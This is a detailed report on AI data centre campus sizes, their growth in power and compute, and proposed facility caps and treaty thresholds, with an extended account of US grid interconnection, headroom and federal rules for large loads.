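# Power supply and the growth of the largest AI campuses to 2030: grid connections, gas turbines, on-site generation and the cost of delaying a size cap

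## What an AI campus is, how its power is measured and what a cap would limit

An AI campus is a group of data centre buildings, on one property or adjoining properties, where companies train and run artificial intelligence models. The largest campuses now draw about one gigawatt (GW) each, or 1,000 megawatts (MW), which is roughly what one large nuclear reactor produces. Because sites of this size are few, expensive and hard to hide, some people who fear the most capable AI systems want governments to control those systems through the hardware. One way to do this is a facility cap, an agreed upper limit on the size of one AI computing site, stated in chips, computing capacity or power.

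### What stands on the site, and why it stands together

Most of the money in a campus goes into its server halls, where racks hold AI chips, ordinary processors, memory and network switches. *Methodology*, the guide to a database that the research organisation Epoch AI builds from satellite images and permits, uses three features together to distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling units around the buildings or on their roofs, rows of diesel backup generators, and an electrical substation. Epoch AI puts the cost at about $38 billion for each gigawatt of computing hardware, with $26 billion in servers and networking and $12 billion in buildings, land and utility works. With that much money in servers, an owner loses heavily for every month spent waiting for electricity and will pay a good deal to shorten the wait.

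Training is the main reason to put so many chips in one place. During training, thousands of chips simultaneously adjust a single enormous set of numbers, the model's parameters. Each chip processes part of the data or the model, then exchanges results with the others before the next step. This exchange happens many thousands of times in a training run, so a slow link leaves expensive chips idle. Cables inside a building carry far more data, with less delay, than fibre between cities.

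People who draft AI treaties rely on the same fact. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, has written a model agreement between the United States and China. Under MIRI's *Summary* (2026), inspectors could restrict the bandwidth between chips, because heavy traffic between chips is a sign of large training runs.

Companies prefer a single site but don't strictly need one, and engineers are making it less important. Epoch AI already lists one Meta data centre, Prometheus, that occupies more than one site. Inference, which means running a finished model for users, needs a single site much less because a small group of chips can handle each request. Companies still put a lot of inference on big campuses, where it can share land, staff and the power supply.

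### Power and computing capacity

A campus's "power" can mean either its IT power or its facility power. IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware. Facility power also includes the power used by cooling equipment and lost in transformers and wiring. Facility power divided by IT power at peak demand is the peak power usage effectiveness, or peak PUE. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, which run huge fleets of their own data centres, and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence. At these ratios, a campus with 1 GW of IT power needs 1.2 or 1.4 GW of facility power, and the additional 200 to 400 MW is equivalent to the output of a sizeable power plant.

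Companies often publish a lower figure because they average over the year. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centres in 2025. But cooling uses the most power on hot afternoons, and the supply has to cover that peak.

Even careful outside estimates of a site's power can be inaccurate. For the campus that Oracle and OpenAI use in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. About seven such buildings would reach a gigawatt.

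Researchers measure a site's computing capacity in H100-equivalents, because neither kind of power measures it. One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one H100, an Nvidia chip that became the industry's standard of comparison. To estimate capacity from power, Epoch AI divides a site's IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network around it, to get the number of chips. It then multiplies that number by the speed of one chip relative to an H100. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a round figure of 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents, or one kilowatt each, which means a gigawatt runs about a million H100s. Newer chips do more calculations per watt, so a gigawatt of them provides more than a million H100-equivalents, and the number rises with each generation.

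The number of H100 equivalents a chip counts as can depend on how many binary digits are used for each number, because that affects the chip's speed. Epoch AI rates the H100 at 8 bits, where it performs 1,979 trillion operations a second. *Article II*, part of a draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website that accompanies a 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI, rates the same chip at 16 bits, where it performs 990 trillion. An H100 counts as one under either method, but a newer chip that improves on the H100 more at 8 bits than at 16 counts for more under Epoch AI's method. A treaty would have to settle which count applies.

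### Four ways to supply a campus

An electricity meter sits where the site's wires connect to the grid. Generators, batteries and switchgear on the site's side of the meter are "behind the meter", and power plants there that feed the campus directly are behind-the-meter generation. People in the industry use "off-grid", "islanded" and "microgrid" almost interchangeably, which causes many pointless disagreements. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, classify power arrangements by what the grid connection allows.

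In the traditional arrangement the grid supplies the campus, and the generators on site start only in an outage.

In the second arrangement, grid-parallel supply, both the grid and the campus's own plant can supply the load. Sites with this arrangement vary widely in how much they rely on the grid. Holbrook and colleagues give the example of a data centre that needs 1,000 MW. If it has 250 MW of its own generation and a full-sized connection, it is an ordinary grid customer with a somewhat smaller bill. If it has 1,200 MW of its own generation and may import only 250 MW, it is close to self-sufficient, but a failure of the whole plant would force it to find 750 MW elsewhere or switch off that much load at once.

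An export-only campus runs on its own power plant and may sell the surplus to the grid, but it may not import power for its computers. It is still electrically part of the grid. Its generators turn in step with all the others, and their combined spinning mass helps steady the supply when something trips.

An off-grid campus has no operating grid connection. In September 2026, OpenAI's site in Shackelford County, Texas, with 1.4 GW of IT power, was about to start up off-grid, powered by more than five hundred piston engines.

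Sites move from one arrangement to another. Many developers treat their own plant as bridge power, which runs the campus until the utility delivers a connection and then becomes the backup. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did this at its first Memphis site. Others want the grid mainly for reliability. Holbrook and colleagues have seen off-grid designs that aim for 99% or 99.9% availability, or about 88 or 9 hours a year without full power. Their owners expect a grid connection to cut those hours by a factor of ten.

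A cap in megawatts would have to apply to what the equipment on the property can consume, whoever generates the power. A cap on only the power a campus takes from the grid would count the nearly self-sufficient site above as 250 MW and the one in Shackelford County as zero.

### What the published proposals would limit

Proposals to restrict AI by treaty mostly set limits on computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. A limit in FLOP restricts the total computation that goes into a model, while a limit in FLOP per second (FLOP/s) restricts how fast a machine or an AI system can work. The limit in FLOP/s is much closer to a limit on size.

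MIRI's agreement is the best known of them. The full text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), aims to postpone superhuman AI, possibly for decades. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 of hardware at 2025 prices, would have to move into a facility that inspectors monitor. Under MIRI's summary, these facilities have no maximum size but should be few enough to watch, which if anything favours large ones. The agreement would put hard limits on training instead, banning runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring inspection of any run above 10²² FLOP.

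The companion treaty on the book's website sets the same threshold of 16. Its definition of a cluster is useful for any cap because it would stop an operator from avoiding the limit by splitting chips between nearby sites. Chips count together if they share a location, if the links between their servers exceed 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work jointly on a task.

Two other proposals do cap computing speed. In Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre proposes a hard limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s on the rate at which an AI system runs and a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP on its training. The essay's appendixes would add closer supervision for any fast-linked cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, including regular permission from a remote authority. *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, is stricter. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's table, it requires a licence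 above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and bans anything above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

The power figures below assume H100s at 16-bit speed and one kilowatt each. With newer chips, the same limits correspond to fewer megawatts.

| Proposal | Supervision begins at | Ceiling on speed | Ceiling on one training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | 16 H100-equivalents (about 0.016 MW) | none | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 0.1 MW) | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10 MW) | 10²⁷ FLOP |
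| Keep the Future Human | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 1 MW) | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 100 MW) | 10²⁷ FLOP |

None of the three states a limit in megawatts, and their ceilings are far below what companies have already built. A one-gigawatt campus of H100s runs at about 10²¹ FLOP/s, ten times Aguirre's ceiling and a hundred times that of *A Narrow Path*. Aguirre's limit applies to each AI system rather than to a whole campus, so a campus this large could in principle stay legal by operating as ten separate clusters, each running its own system. He suggests that each chip could have a built-in list of the other chips it may connect to, which would cap the size of a cluster regardless of the size of the building.

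A facility cap by itself would slow each training run but would not limit the total computation the run could use. At full speed, the one-gigawatt campus would reach MIRI's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 17 minutes and Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in 12 days, though real runs are slower. A campus a tenth the size would reach the same totals in ten times as long.

One proposal would fix the size of sites without naming a number. In *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office describes a US bill to stop new data centres and the expansion of existing ones until Congress passes wider AI legislation. The law would freeze the largest American site at whatever size it had reached when the law took effect. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, object that a ban on construction in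 one country does not directly address the danger and leaves room for someone to build a dangerous system anyway. Both work at ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superhuman AI itself.

Other plans do not regulate by site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) classes thousands of high-end chips as a "large-scale" cluster even when they are spread over many locations. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would let companies keep all their hardware but would regulate its use, for instance by reserving 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research with published results.

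### A cap in megawatts and a cap in computing capacity

If governments capped IT power at 1 GW when chips needed one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, the largest legal site would hold a million H100-equivalents. If the next chips did twice as much work per watt, the owner could refit the same halls to hold two million without exceeding the cap. A cap of one million H100-equivalents would forbid that refit, but it would also begin to limit 500 MW sites, which could now reach it. Aguirre accepts as a drawback that limits on computing apply to smaller and smaller clusters as hardware improves, eventually perhaps to single chips.

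A shortage of electricity can directly keep a company from reaching a cap set in megawatts, but it is only a partial barrier to reaching a cap on computing capacity, because the company can replace old chips with better ones on its existing power supply. Whether a megawatt cap counts IT power or facility power matters less but still makes a difference. Under a cap of 1 GW of facility power, a campus with a ratio of facility to IT power of 1.2 could run 833 MW of computing hardware, and one with a ratio of 1.4 could run only 714 MW.

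A campus's power is much easier to check from outside than its computing capacity. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program reading satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. A gigawatt campus is easy to find, but its power is harder to measure. Epoch AI reckons that its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so a site 30% over the limit might appear to comply until someone read its meters. Inspectors enforcing a computing cap would also need to know which chips are inside.

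Any such agreement would take years to negotiate, and the sites could keep growing in the meantime. Clark's *Import AI 421* quotes MIRI researchers as saying that a related task, the international tracking of AI chips, "will only become more difficult if delayed". But a campus also needs electricity, and connecting a large one to the grid can take years. If access to power already slows the growth of the largest sites, they might not be much bigger than they are today when a cap is agreed, so less might be lost by waiting.

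## How large the biggest campuses are and how fast they have grown

At the end of 2026, the largest known AI campus is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI puts the campus's IT power at 1,246 MW in the newest version of its dataset, which covers 99 sites. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which runs Amazon's own chips for the AI company Anthropic, is second with 1,037 MW. The Oracle and OpenAI campus in Abilene has 824 MW, Meta's Prometheus has 676 MW, and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta has 636 MW.

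New Carlisle was still first in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), published on 6 November, with the same 1,037 MW, and Colossus 2 was second with 946 MW. SpaceXAI was still extending Colossus 2, and Epoch AI has since raised its figure for the site by 300 MW. Epoch AI updates its pages at different times, so they often give different figures for the same site. The figures here are the newest for each site unless a date is given.

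Average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of these capacities, because some chips are idle or under maintenance. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

Five campuses should pass 1.5 GW of IT power by the end of 2028 if their owners keep to their plans.

| Site | Owner of the chips | IT power now (MW) | Planned IT power (MW) | Expected completion | Main power source |
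|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | 369 | 2,263 | Q2 2028 | Grid |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | 0 | 2,064 | 2028 | Gas |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 1,925 | Q1 2028 | Grid |
| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle | 0 | 1,750 | Q4 2028 | Fuel cells |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,531 | Q1 2027 | Gas |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 824 | Complete | Mixed |

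Hyperion's place in the table is the least certain. It was fourth in the November ranking, with 1,632 MW in 2028, but Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, which appears to be later, gives 2,064 MW. The completion date in the table is for the smaller plan. Figures in company announcements can look even larger because they often count facility power, which includes cooling and losses. DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) gives New Carlisle's final size as 2.2 GW, which is roughly the facility power needed for 1,925 MW of IT power.

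The ranking also depends on how a campus is defined. Epoch AI groups buildings that are close together, usually within 10 km, and share a hardware owner or an operator. At Abilene, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), OpenAI dropped a plan to expand to 2.1 GW of facility power, and Microsoft then took an adjacent 900 MW site from the same developer, Crusoe. Epoch AI lists the two sites separately. Under a treaty that counted adjoining properties together, they would be a single campus of about 2.1 GW of facility power, roughly what Colossus 2 will need when it is finished.

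### How Epoch AI measures a site from outside

Most of the power estimates start from cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat, so the cooling has to match the IT load. Epoch AI counts the cooling units in satellite images, measures their fans and estimates how much heat each unit can remove, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. It multiplies that capacity by the number of units, then divides by an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies. One building in Google's Omaha data centre has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, from which Epoch AI estimated 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit for the building listed a water flow that converts to about 212 MW.

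The method gives a wrong estimate if the analyst misidentifies the type of cooler. Epoch AI first mistook the equipment at Fairwater Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The units were air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat.

Air quality permits are a second source of evidence on campus size. A data centre with diesel backup generators normally needs one, and the permit lists the number and size of the generators. Owners have usually bought enough backup to run the whole site at peak load, though this is less and less true of the largest AI campuses.

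A count of the chips is better evidence than either, but harder to get. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* draws on SpaceX's filing for its initial public offering, which lists batches of 110,000, 110,000 and at least 220,000 Nvidia chips. Epoch AI estimates that their servers need about 830 MW. Adding 14% for the other computing equipment gives 946 MW, the figure in the November ranking. Each chip does about as much 8-bit arithmetic as two and a half H100s, so 440,000 of them equal 1.11 million H100s. The cooling visible from above could support about 850 MW and the gas turbines about 900 MW, so the three kinds of evidence roughly agree.

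New Carlisle's power is harder to estimate because Amazon cools the buildings with outside air and has no large fans in view, so the cooling model does not apply. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* relies instead on filings, chip efficiency and the state of the roofs and generators. As a rule of thumb, a building starts operating five months after its roof is complete. Amazon's cloud chief confirmed one stage in October 2025, when he said that about 500,000 chips were running in Indiana, which fits the first seven buildings. The latest step, from 910 to 1,037 MW in October 2026, is an estimate from building progress because the last detailed satellite image is from June.

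Epoch AI's usual error range, a factor of 1.4, puts New Carlisle between 740 and 1,450 MW, so nobody outside the companies can be sure that it is smaller than Colossus 2. The cooling model was more accurate than that where Epoch AI could check it against another figure. Its estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference value, although product specifications would allow errors of a factor of two. Opening dates can be off by six months either way.

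Estimates of computing capacity are usually less certain than estimates of power, because Epoch AI often has to guess which chips a site uses from what its owner is known to have bought. Epoch AI's log of changes, *AI data centers updates*, shows that the estimated computing capacity of a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents when Epoch AI revised its view of which chips were inside. The site's power hardly changed. Rankings of the largest sites can also change. In the spring, Epoch AI credited Prometheus with more computing capacity than any other site in the world, but a 96-site version of the dataset from the autumn leaves it out of the top five. The newest version ranks it fourth.

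Epoch AI's database could also be missing whole campuses. It covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30 to 79%. Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, so it is less likely to have missed those, but it could have missed a large one outside the United States. The research firm SemiAnalysis tracks 5,000 facilities using similar evidence, according to *Data Centers 2026* (2026), but it sells its results, so Epoch AI's are the ones outsiders can check.

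### Growth in computing capacity

In June 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the record for computing capacity at one site had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year, doubling every seven months. The estimate comes from a straight line fitted to the logarithms of ten observations, which include only sites that beat every earlier one. The series starts in August 2024, when a Google data centre in Papillion, Nebraska, held about 80,000 H100-equivalents and xAI was starting up the first Colossus, and ends in May 2026 with Prometheus at about 760,000. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found slightly slower growth for the leading AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, with a doubling every nine months.

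The growth rate is based on only ten observations, each of them an estimate. Epoch AI therefore ran 1,000 simulations, randomly shifting the sizes and dates within their likely errors and refitting the line each time. The middle 90% of the results ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold growth a year. Epoch AI calls this range illustrative, not a true confidence interval. If a size cap were delayed by two years, the biggest site would grow about fivefold in that time at the low rate, elevenfold at the central rate and 26-fold at the high rate.

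Epoch AI expected growth to be uneven. In June, Colossus 2 was about to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI forecast that no site would be much larger until the second half of 2027. Three campuses would then overtake it: Google's Goodnight in October 2027 with 2 million, QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa in November with 3.5 million, and Hyperion in January 2028 with 3.7 million. If the campuses meet these dates, the size of the largest campus would be back on trend by around early 2028.

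Colossus 2 has since grown to 1.475 million, almost exactly on the trend line for the record in late 2026. If SpaceXAI finishes its next building on time, the site will have about 1.8 million in February 2027, still close to the line. So the pause now looks shorter than it did in June, and may last from spring to autumn 2027.

The return to trend is less certain. The trend line reaches about 5.3 million by January 2028, so Hyperion at 3.7 million would only get back to the bottom of the range that Epoch AI considers consistent with past growth. The newer plan for Hyperion, at 5.24 million, would roughly match the trend, but only if Meta had the whole campus running by then. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected only the first phase to be running in January 2028 and could give no date for the rest.

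### Growth in power

Power has grown more slowly. In a September 2026 study, Epoch AI applied the same method to IT power and found six records since mid-2024, rising from 237 MW at Papillion to 946 MW at Colossus 2. The fitted growth rate is 2.3 times a year (90% confidence interval 1.9 to 2.7), or a doubling every ten months.

The construction plans imply slower growth. From New Carlisle's 1,037 MW in November 2026 to Fairwater Wisconsin's 2,263 MW in May 2028, the record would grow by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Starting from Colossus 2's newer figure of 1,246 MW, the factor would be about 1.5. Epoch AI also got 1.5 for the planned records when it fitted separate lines to the past and planned ones. The three records it expected in 2028 are each about half the size predicted by the old trend, which would have a site of roughly 4.5 GW running by May 2028.

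The evidence for this slowdown is weak, as Epoch AI itself stresses, so it gives only weak support to the hope that electricity will hold the largest sites back. When Epoch AI varied the six past records within their likely errors, some of the fitted growth rates were as low as 1.5 times a year, and compared with the slower rates the planned sites would not be a slowdown. The list of planned sites is also incomplete, because Epoch AI includes a future campus only once construction has started. A company that builds as fast as SpaceXAI could break ground in early 2027 and still set a record in 2028. However, Epoch AI believes it has found most of the record holders through 2028.

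Computing capacity has grown faster than power because newer chips do more computing per watt, which can be measured by dividing each site's H100-equivalents by its IT power. The figures for the first Colossus, also in Memphis, are from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*.

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Colossus 1 | 340 | 276,000 | 810 |
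| Colossus 2 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (planned) | 2,263 | 4,528,000 | 2,000 |
| Hyperion (planned) | 2,064 | 5,240,000 | 2,540 |

Hyperion would be 1.7 times as large as Colossus 2 is today by power and 3.6 times as large by computing capacity, so it would do about 2.1 times as much computing per megawatt.

The last two rows assume which chips Meta and Microsoft will be able to buy in 2027 and 2028, so they are much less certain than the row for Colossus 2. Computing capacity per megawatt depends on the chip supplier as well as the year. New Carlisle opened later than Colossus 1 but has slightly less capacity per megawatt, because Amazon's Trainium2 chip provides less computing per megawatt than Nvidia's chips of the same period. Abilene has a fifth less power than New Carlisle but 25% more computing capacity. Even the buildings that Amazon plans to add by 2028,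 with its newer Trainium3 chips, would provide only about 1,050 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

The largest site today is Colossus 2, and in May 2028 it would be Fairwater Wisconsin. Between the two, power at the largest site would grow by a factor of 1.5 a year and computing capacity by a factor of 2.2. The difference comes from efficiency, which would improve by a factor of about 1.4 a year. At that rate, refitting a campus after about two years would double its computing capacity on the same power supply.

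### Construction times and missed dates

Epoch AI measures construction time from the first visible land clearing to when a site can draw 1 GW of facility power, which is a lower bar than 1 GW of IT power. The dates are approximate because detailed images arrive months apart. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), construction times ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, though many were still forecasts. The one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2.

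Colossus 2 took under 16 months, from February 2025 to June 2026. New Carlisle took about 25 months from its first land clearing in February 2024, or 18 months if construction started in September 2024, as DataCenterNews reports. Abilene took between 24 and 30 months. Colossus 2 took about 21 months to reach 1 GW of IT power, and New Carlisle took about 32.

The same announcement, from November 2025, listed five campuses that would probably pass 1 GW of facility power during 2026 and gave a month for each. The table compares those dates with Epoch AI's later estimates. For the two campuses that have not reached 1 GW, the range reflects Epoch AI's two standard ratios of facility to IT power.

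| Site | Forecast month for 1 GW | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | Not yet: 0.76 to 0.89 GW |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | Not yet: 0.81 to 0.95 GW |
| Abilene | July 2026 | Between late May and early November 2026 |

At least four of the five were late, two of them by more than six months. Because power at the largest site has doubled every ten months, a four-month delay leaves the largest site's power about a quarter below the forecast for a given date. However, Colossus 2, the largest site, had met its forecast by the end of the year. Epoch AI had expected it to have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and it now has slightly more.

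Plans further ahead have changed more. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected that the Wisconsin campus would have four huge buildings and use 3.3 GW by late 2027. The first building opened in April 2026, a month behind forecast and 33 months after Microsoft began clearing land. Microsoft then replaced the design for the rest of the site. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now lists eleven buildings, with completion in May 2028, about eight months later than before. The new total of 2,263 MW is lower mostly because it excludes cooling and losses. Including them brings it to between 2.7 and 3.2 GW.

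The 2028 dates in the first table could slip in the same way. Epoch AI expects nine of Fairwater's buildings to open together after an average two-year build. It expects 14 of New Carlisle's buildings to take as long as the first 16 did. Stargate New Mexico is due at the end of 2028, but Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, found that no buildings had started to go up there by April 2026, seven months after construction began.

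Campuses can open late for reasons other than a shortage of electricity. Microsoft redesigned its Wisconsin campus, and some buildings at New Carlisle still lacked roofs and generators. But SpaceXAI, the fastest builder, did install gas turbines to avoid waiting for the grid. It put them just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because approval was quicker there. SpaceXAI reached 1 GW of facility power in about ten months less than Amazon, but it also had a head start because its site already had a building.

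## Connecting a gigawatt campus to the grid

The wait that SpaceXAI avoided begins when a developer asks the local utility for power. The request has to cover the campus's peak facility power, not just its IT power. The owner of the high-voltage lines, which is either the utility or a separate transmission company, studies the request with the regional grid operator. The operator balances supply and demand over a much wider area than the utility does. PJM, the largest American operator, covers all or part of 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois, and ERCOT covers most of Texas.

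### From application to first power

With the application, the developer submits a schedule of the power it wants each year and a computer model of the campus's electrical behaviour. Grid engineers need the model because servers switch to their backup supply when the voltage dips, which can suddenly remove a large amount of demand from the grid. In July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data centre load dropped off the grid this way in northern Virginia. By August 2026, ERCOT (2026) had reviewed 290 models and found only about 18% acceptable at the first attempt.

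The engineers then check whether the new load would overload any line or transformer, whether breakers could still interrupt a short circuit, and whether the grid would stay stable after a fault. The answers depend on which other projects are coming. In Texas, transmission companies used to study each project separately. According to ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Process Update* (2026), each new study could invalidate earlier results, even for projects that already had initial approval.

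Applying for a grid connection costs very little compared with building a gigawatt campus, so a developer can afford to apply in several places and build in one. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), the grid operator for much of the Great Plains, charges a $10,000 fee and takes deposits of up to $300,000 for its main studies, according to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's (FERC's) *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026).

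The large sums come later. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) write in the SemiAnalysis report *US Grid Constraints* that utilities now often want letters of credit, security deposits or take-or-pay contracts, under which the customer pays for an agreed amount even if it uses less. The data centre company Switch arranged a multi-billion-dollar letter-of-credit facility in 2026 to back such obligations.

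After both sides sign, the utility orders transformers and high-voltage breakers, builds a substation and strengthens the network where the study found it too weak. Most of the delay occurs at this stage. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe a typical case in which a utility promises 500 MW for 2027 and later moves the date to 2029 because it cannot get the equipment sooner. The utility often pays no penalty.

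Power then arrives in stages, which suits a campus that opens one building at a time. In Texas, a large load must also pass a stability assessment before it can switch on. ERCOT runs the assessment four times a year, so a developer who misses a deadline must wait three months for the next one.

| Step | Time if all goes well | Usual cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Application and model | Weeks to a few months | Faulty models, missing proof of land or financing |
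| System study | 9 to 12 months under the newest rules | Restudies when other projects join or leave |
| Agreement and security | About a month | Financing |
| Substation and network upgrades | 18 months or more | Transformers, breakers, new lines |
| Final assessment and switching on | 5 to 8 months in Texas, partly during construction | Missed deadlines, government pauses |

These times add up to two and a half or three years. A connection that needs a long new line or a new power plant takes longer.

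### The queue for loads and the queue for power plants

A campus waits in a queue of loads, which are projects that will draw power from the grid. Power plants wait in a separate queue for permission to supply power. News reports often mistake the size of one queue for the other, which is easy to do in Texas because the totals are similar. In January 2025, ERCOT's queue of power plants and batteries held about 384 GW. In June 2026, its queue of loads held 438 GW, almost 90% of it data centres (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). Six weeks later, the estimate for the load queue was 474 GW. Peak demand on the whole Texas grid was about 85 GW in 2023.

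Most of those campuses will never be built, at least not in Texas. The load queue is large mainly because it is cheap to apply.

Power plants apply to PJM for a connection and go through a common series of studies. A campus usually goes through its utility, which already buys transmission service and notifies PJM that it has a new load to serve. A campus can therefore get its connection while thousands of megawatts of power plants are still waiting, and vice versa.

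The queue for new power plants still affects the campus indirectly, because the region needs their output. Much of PJM's problem now arises after the connection studies are finished. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues count roughly 57 GW of projects that have completed their studies and received or signed connection agreements. But since 2020, developers have abandoned about 24 GW of projects with signed agreements, including 13.5 GW of gas plants, mostly because they could not get permits, equipment or financing.

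### Accredited capacity and headroom

Planners count a power plant at its accredited capacity, which is lower than its full rated output because some plants will be broken, short of fuel or without sunlight when demand is highest. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from the think tank CSIS, applies PJM's ratings to the national fleet: 95% for nuclear, 84% for coal, 78% for gas, 34% for onshore wind and 13% for solar. Gas is rated below coal because its fuel supply can fail in winter storms. Solar's rating falls as a region builds more of it, because all the panels stop producing at about the same time in the evening.

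The United States added 172 GW of rated capacity between 2010 and about 2025, but CSIS finds that accredited capacity stagnated and may have fallen, because wind and solar replaced coal.

A region's headroom is the accredited capacity it has left for new customers:

headroom = accredited supply − peak demand − required reserves

PJM buys most of its capacity in auctions, where owners of power plants commit to being available in a future year. For the year starting in June 2027, the auction cleared 134,478 MW of accredited capacity. By Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues' figures, peak demand and required reserves together came to 140,995 MW:

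134,478 − 140,995 = −6,517 MW

PJM puts the gap slightly higher, at about 6.6 GW. At the ratings above, filling the smaller gap would take 8.4 GW of gas plants, 6.9 GW of nuclear plants or 50 GW of solar panels.

PJM will still have more power plants than it needs on an ordinary day, but its reserve margin, measured by rated output, is 14.4% against a target of 20%. PJM sets the target so that it should run short about once in ten years, and a smaller margin makes shortages more likely. PJM expected peak demand to rise by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with 30 GW of that coming from data centres, so the gap in the reserve margin will shrink if developers build fewer data centres than forecast.

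Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect US headroom to turn negative by 2027. They forecast 21 GW of new data centre demand in 2026, against about 15 GW of new accredited capacity a year. Outsiders cannot check the model behind these figures, though the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards, also expects shortfalls in 13 of its 23 areas within a decade. Some locations can still have headroom during a national shortage. Utilities often do not know exactly how much they have, and the best developers find places with more than the official figures show.

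### New federal rules and PJM

In October 2025 the US Secretary of Energy asked FERC to consider a single national procedure for connecting large loads, in rulemaking RM26-4. FERC has not issued one. Instead, on 18 June 2026 it ordered each of the six regional operators it regulates to defend its own rules or propose better ones. ERCOT is not among them, because the Texas grid is largely outside FERC's authority. The orders did not change any operator's rules, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner in *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. FERC left RM26-4 open, so a national rule is still possible.

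Five operators have now filed their proposals (Patel 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM wants to study large loads and power plants together in a one-year review (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). A joint review could pair a new campus with a new plant nearby and avoid upgrades that either would need alone. The proposals won't help developers until FERC accepts them, and FERC has told the operators not to disrupt existing deals.

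PJM's rules for co-location are further along. A co-located campus connects on the power plant's side of the point where the plant meets the grid. In December 2025, FERC found these rules unclear and unfair and ordered PJM to offer new kinds of transmission service. In June 2026, FERC settled some of the terms and told PJM to rewrite others.

A co-located campus will be able to reserve a fixed amount of grid power, or take power only when the network has some to spare. If it wants full service, it can take interruptible service until the utility finishes the upgrades. The campus described earlier, which has its own plant and needs 1,000 MW but may import only 250 MW, could reserve just the 250 MW. Similarly, PJM will need to study only the part of a plant's output that doesn't go to the campus. Mondaq's *FERC Directs Revisions to Enable Co-Located Load Data Centers and Generation* gives the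 example of a 1,000 MW plant that sends 900 MW to a campus beside it, which leaves 100 MW for PJM to study.

PJM's expedited track is a temporary route, alongside the normal queue, for large power plant projects only. FERC told PJM to have it ready by August 2026. A campus benefits only once the plants are running. PJM is also planning a special purchase of capacity to cover the shortfall.

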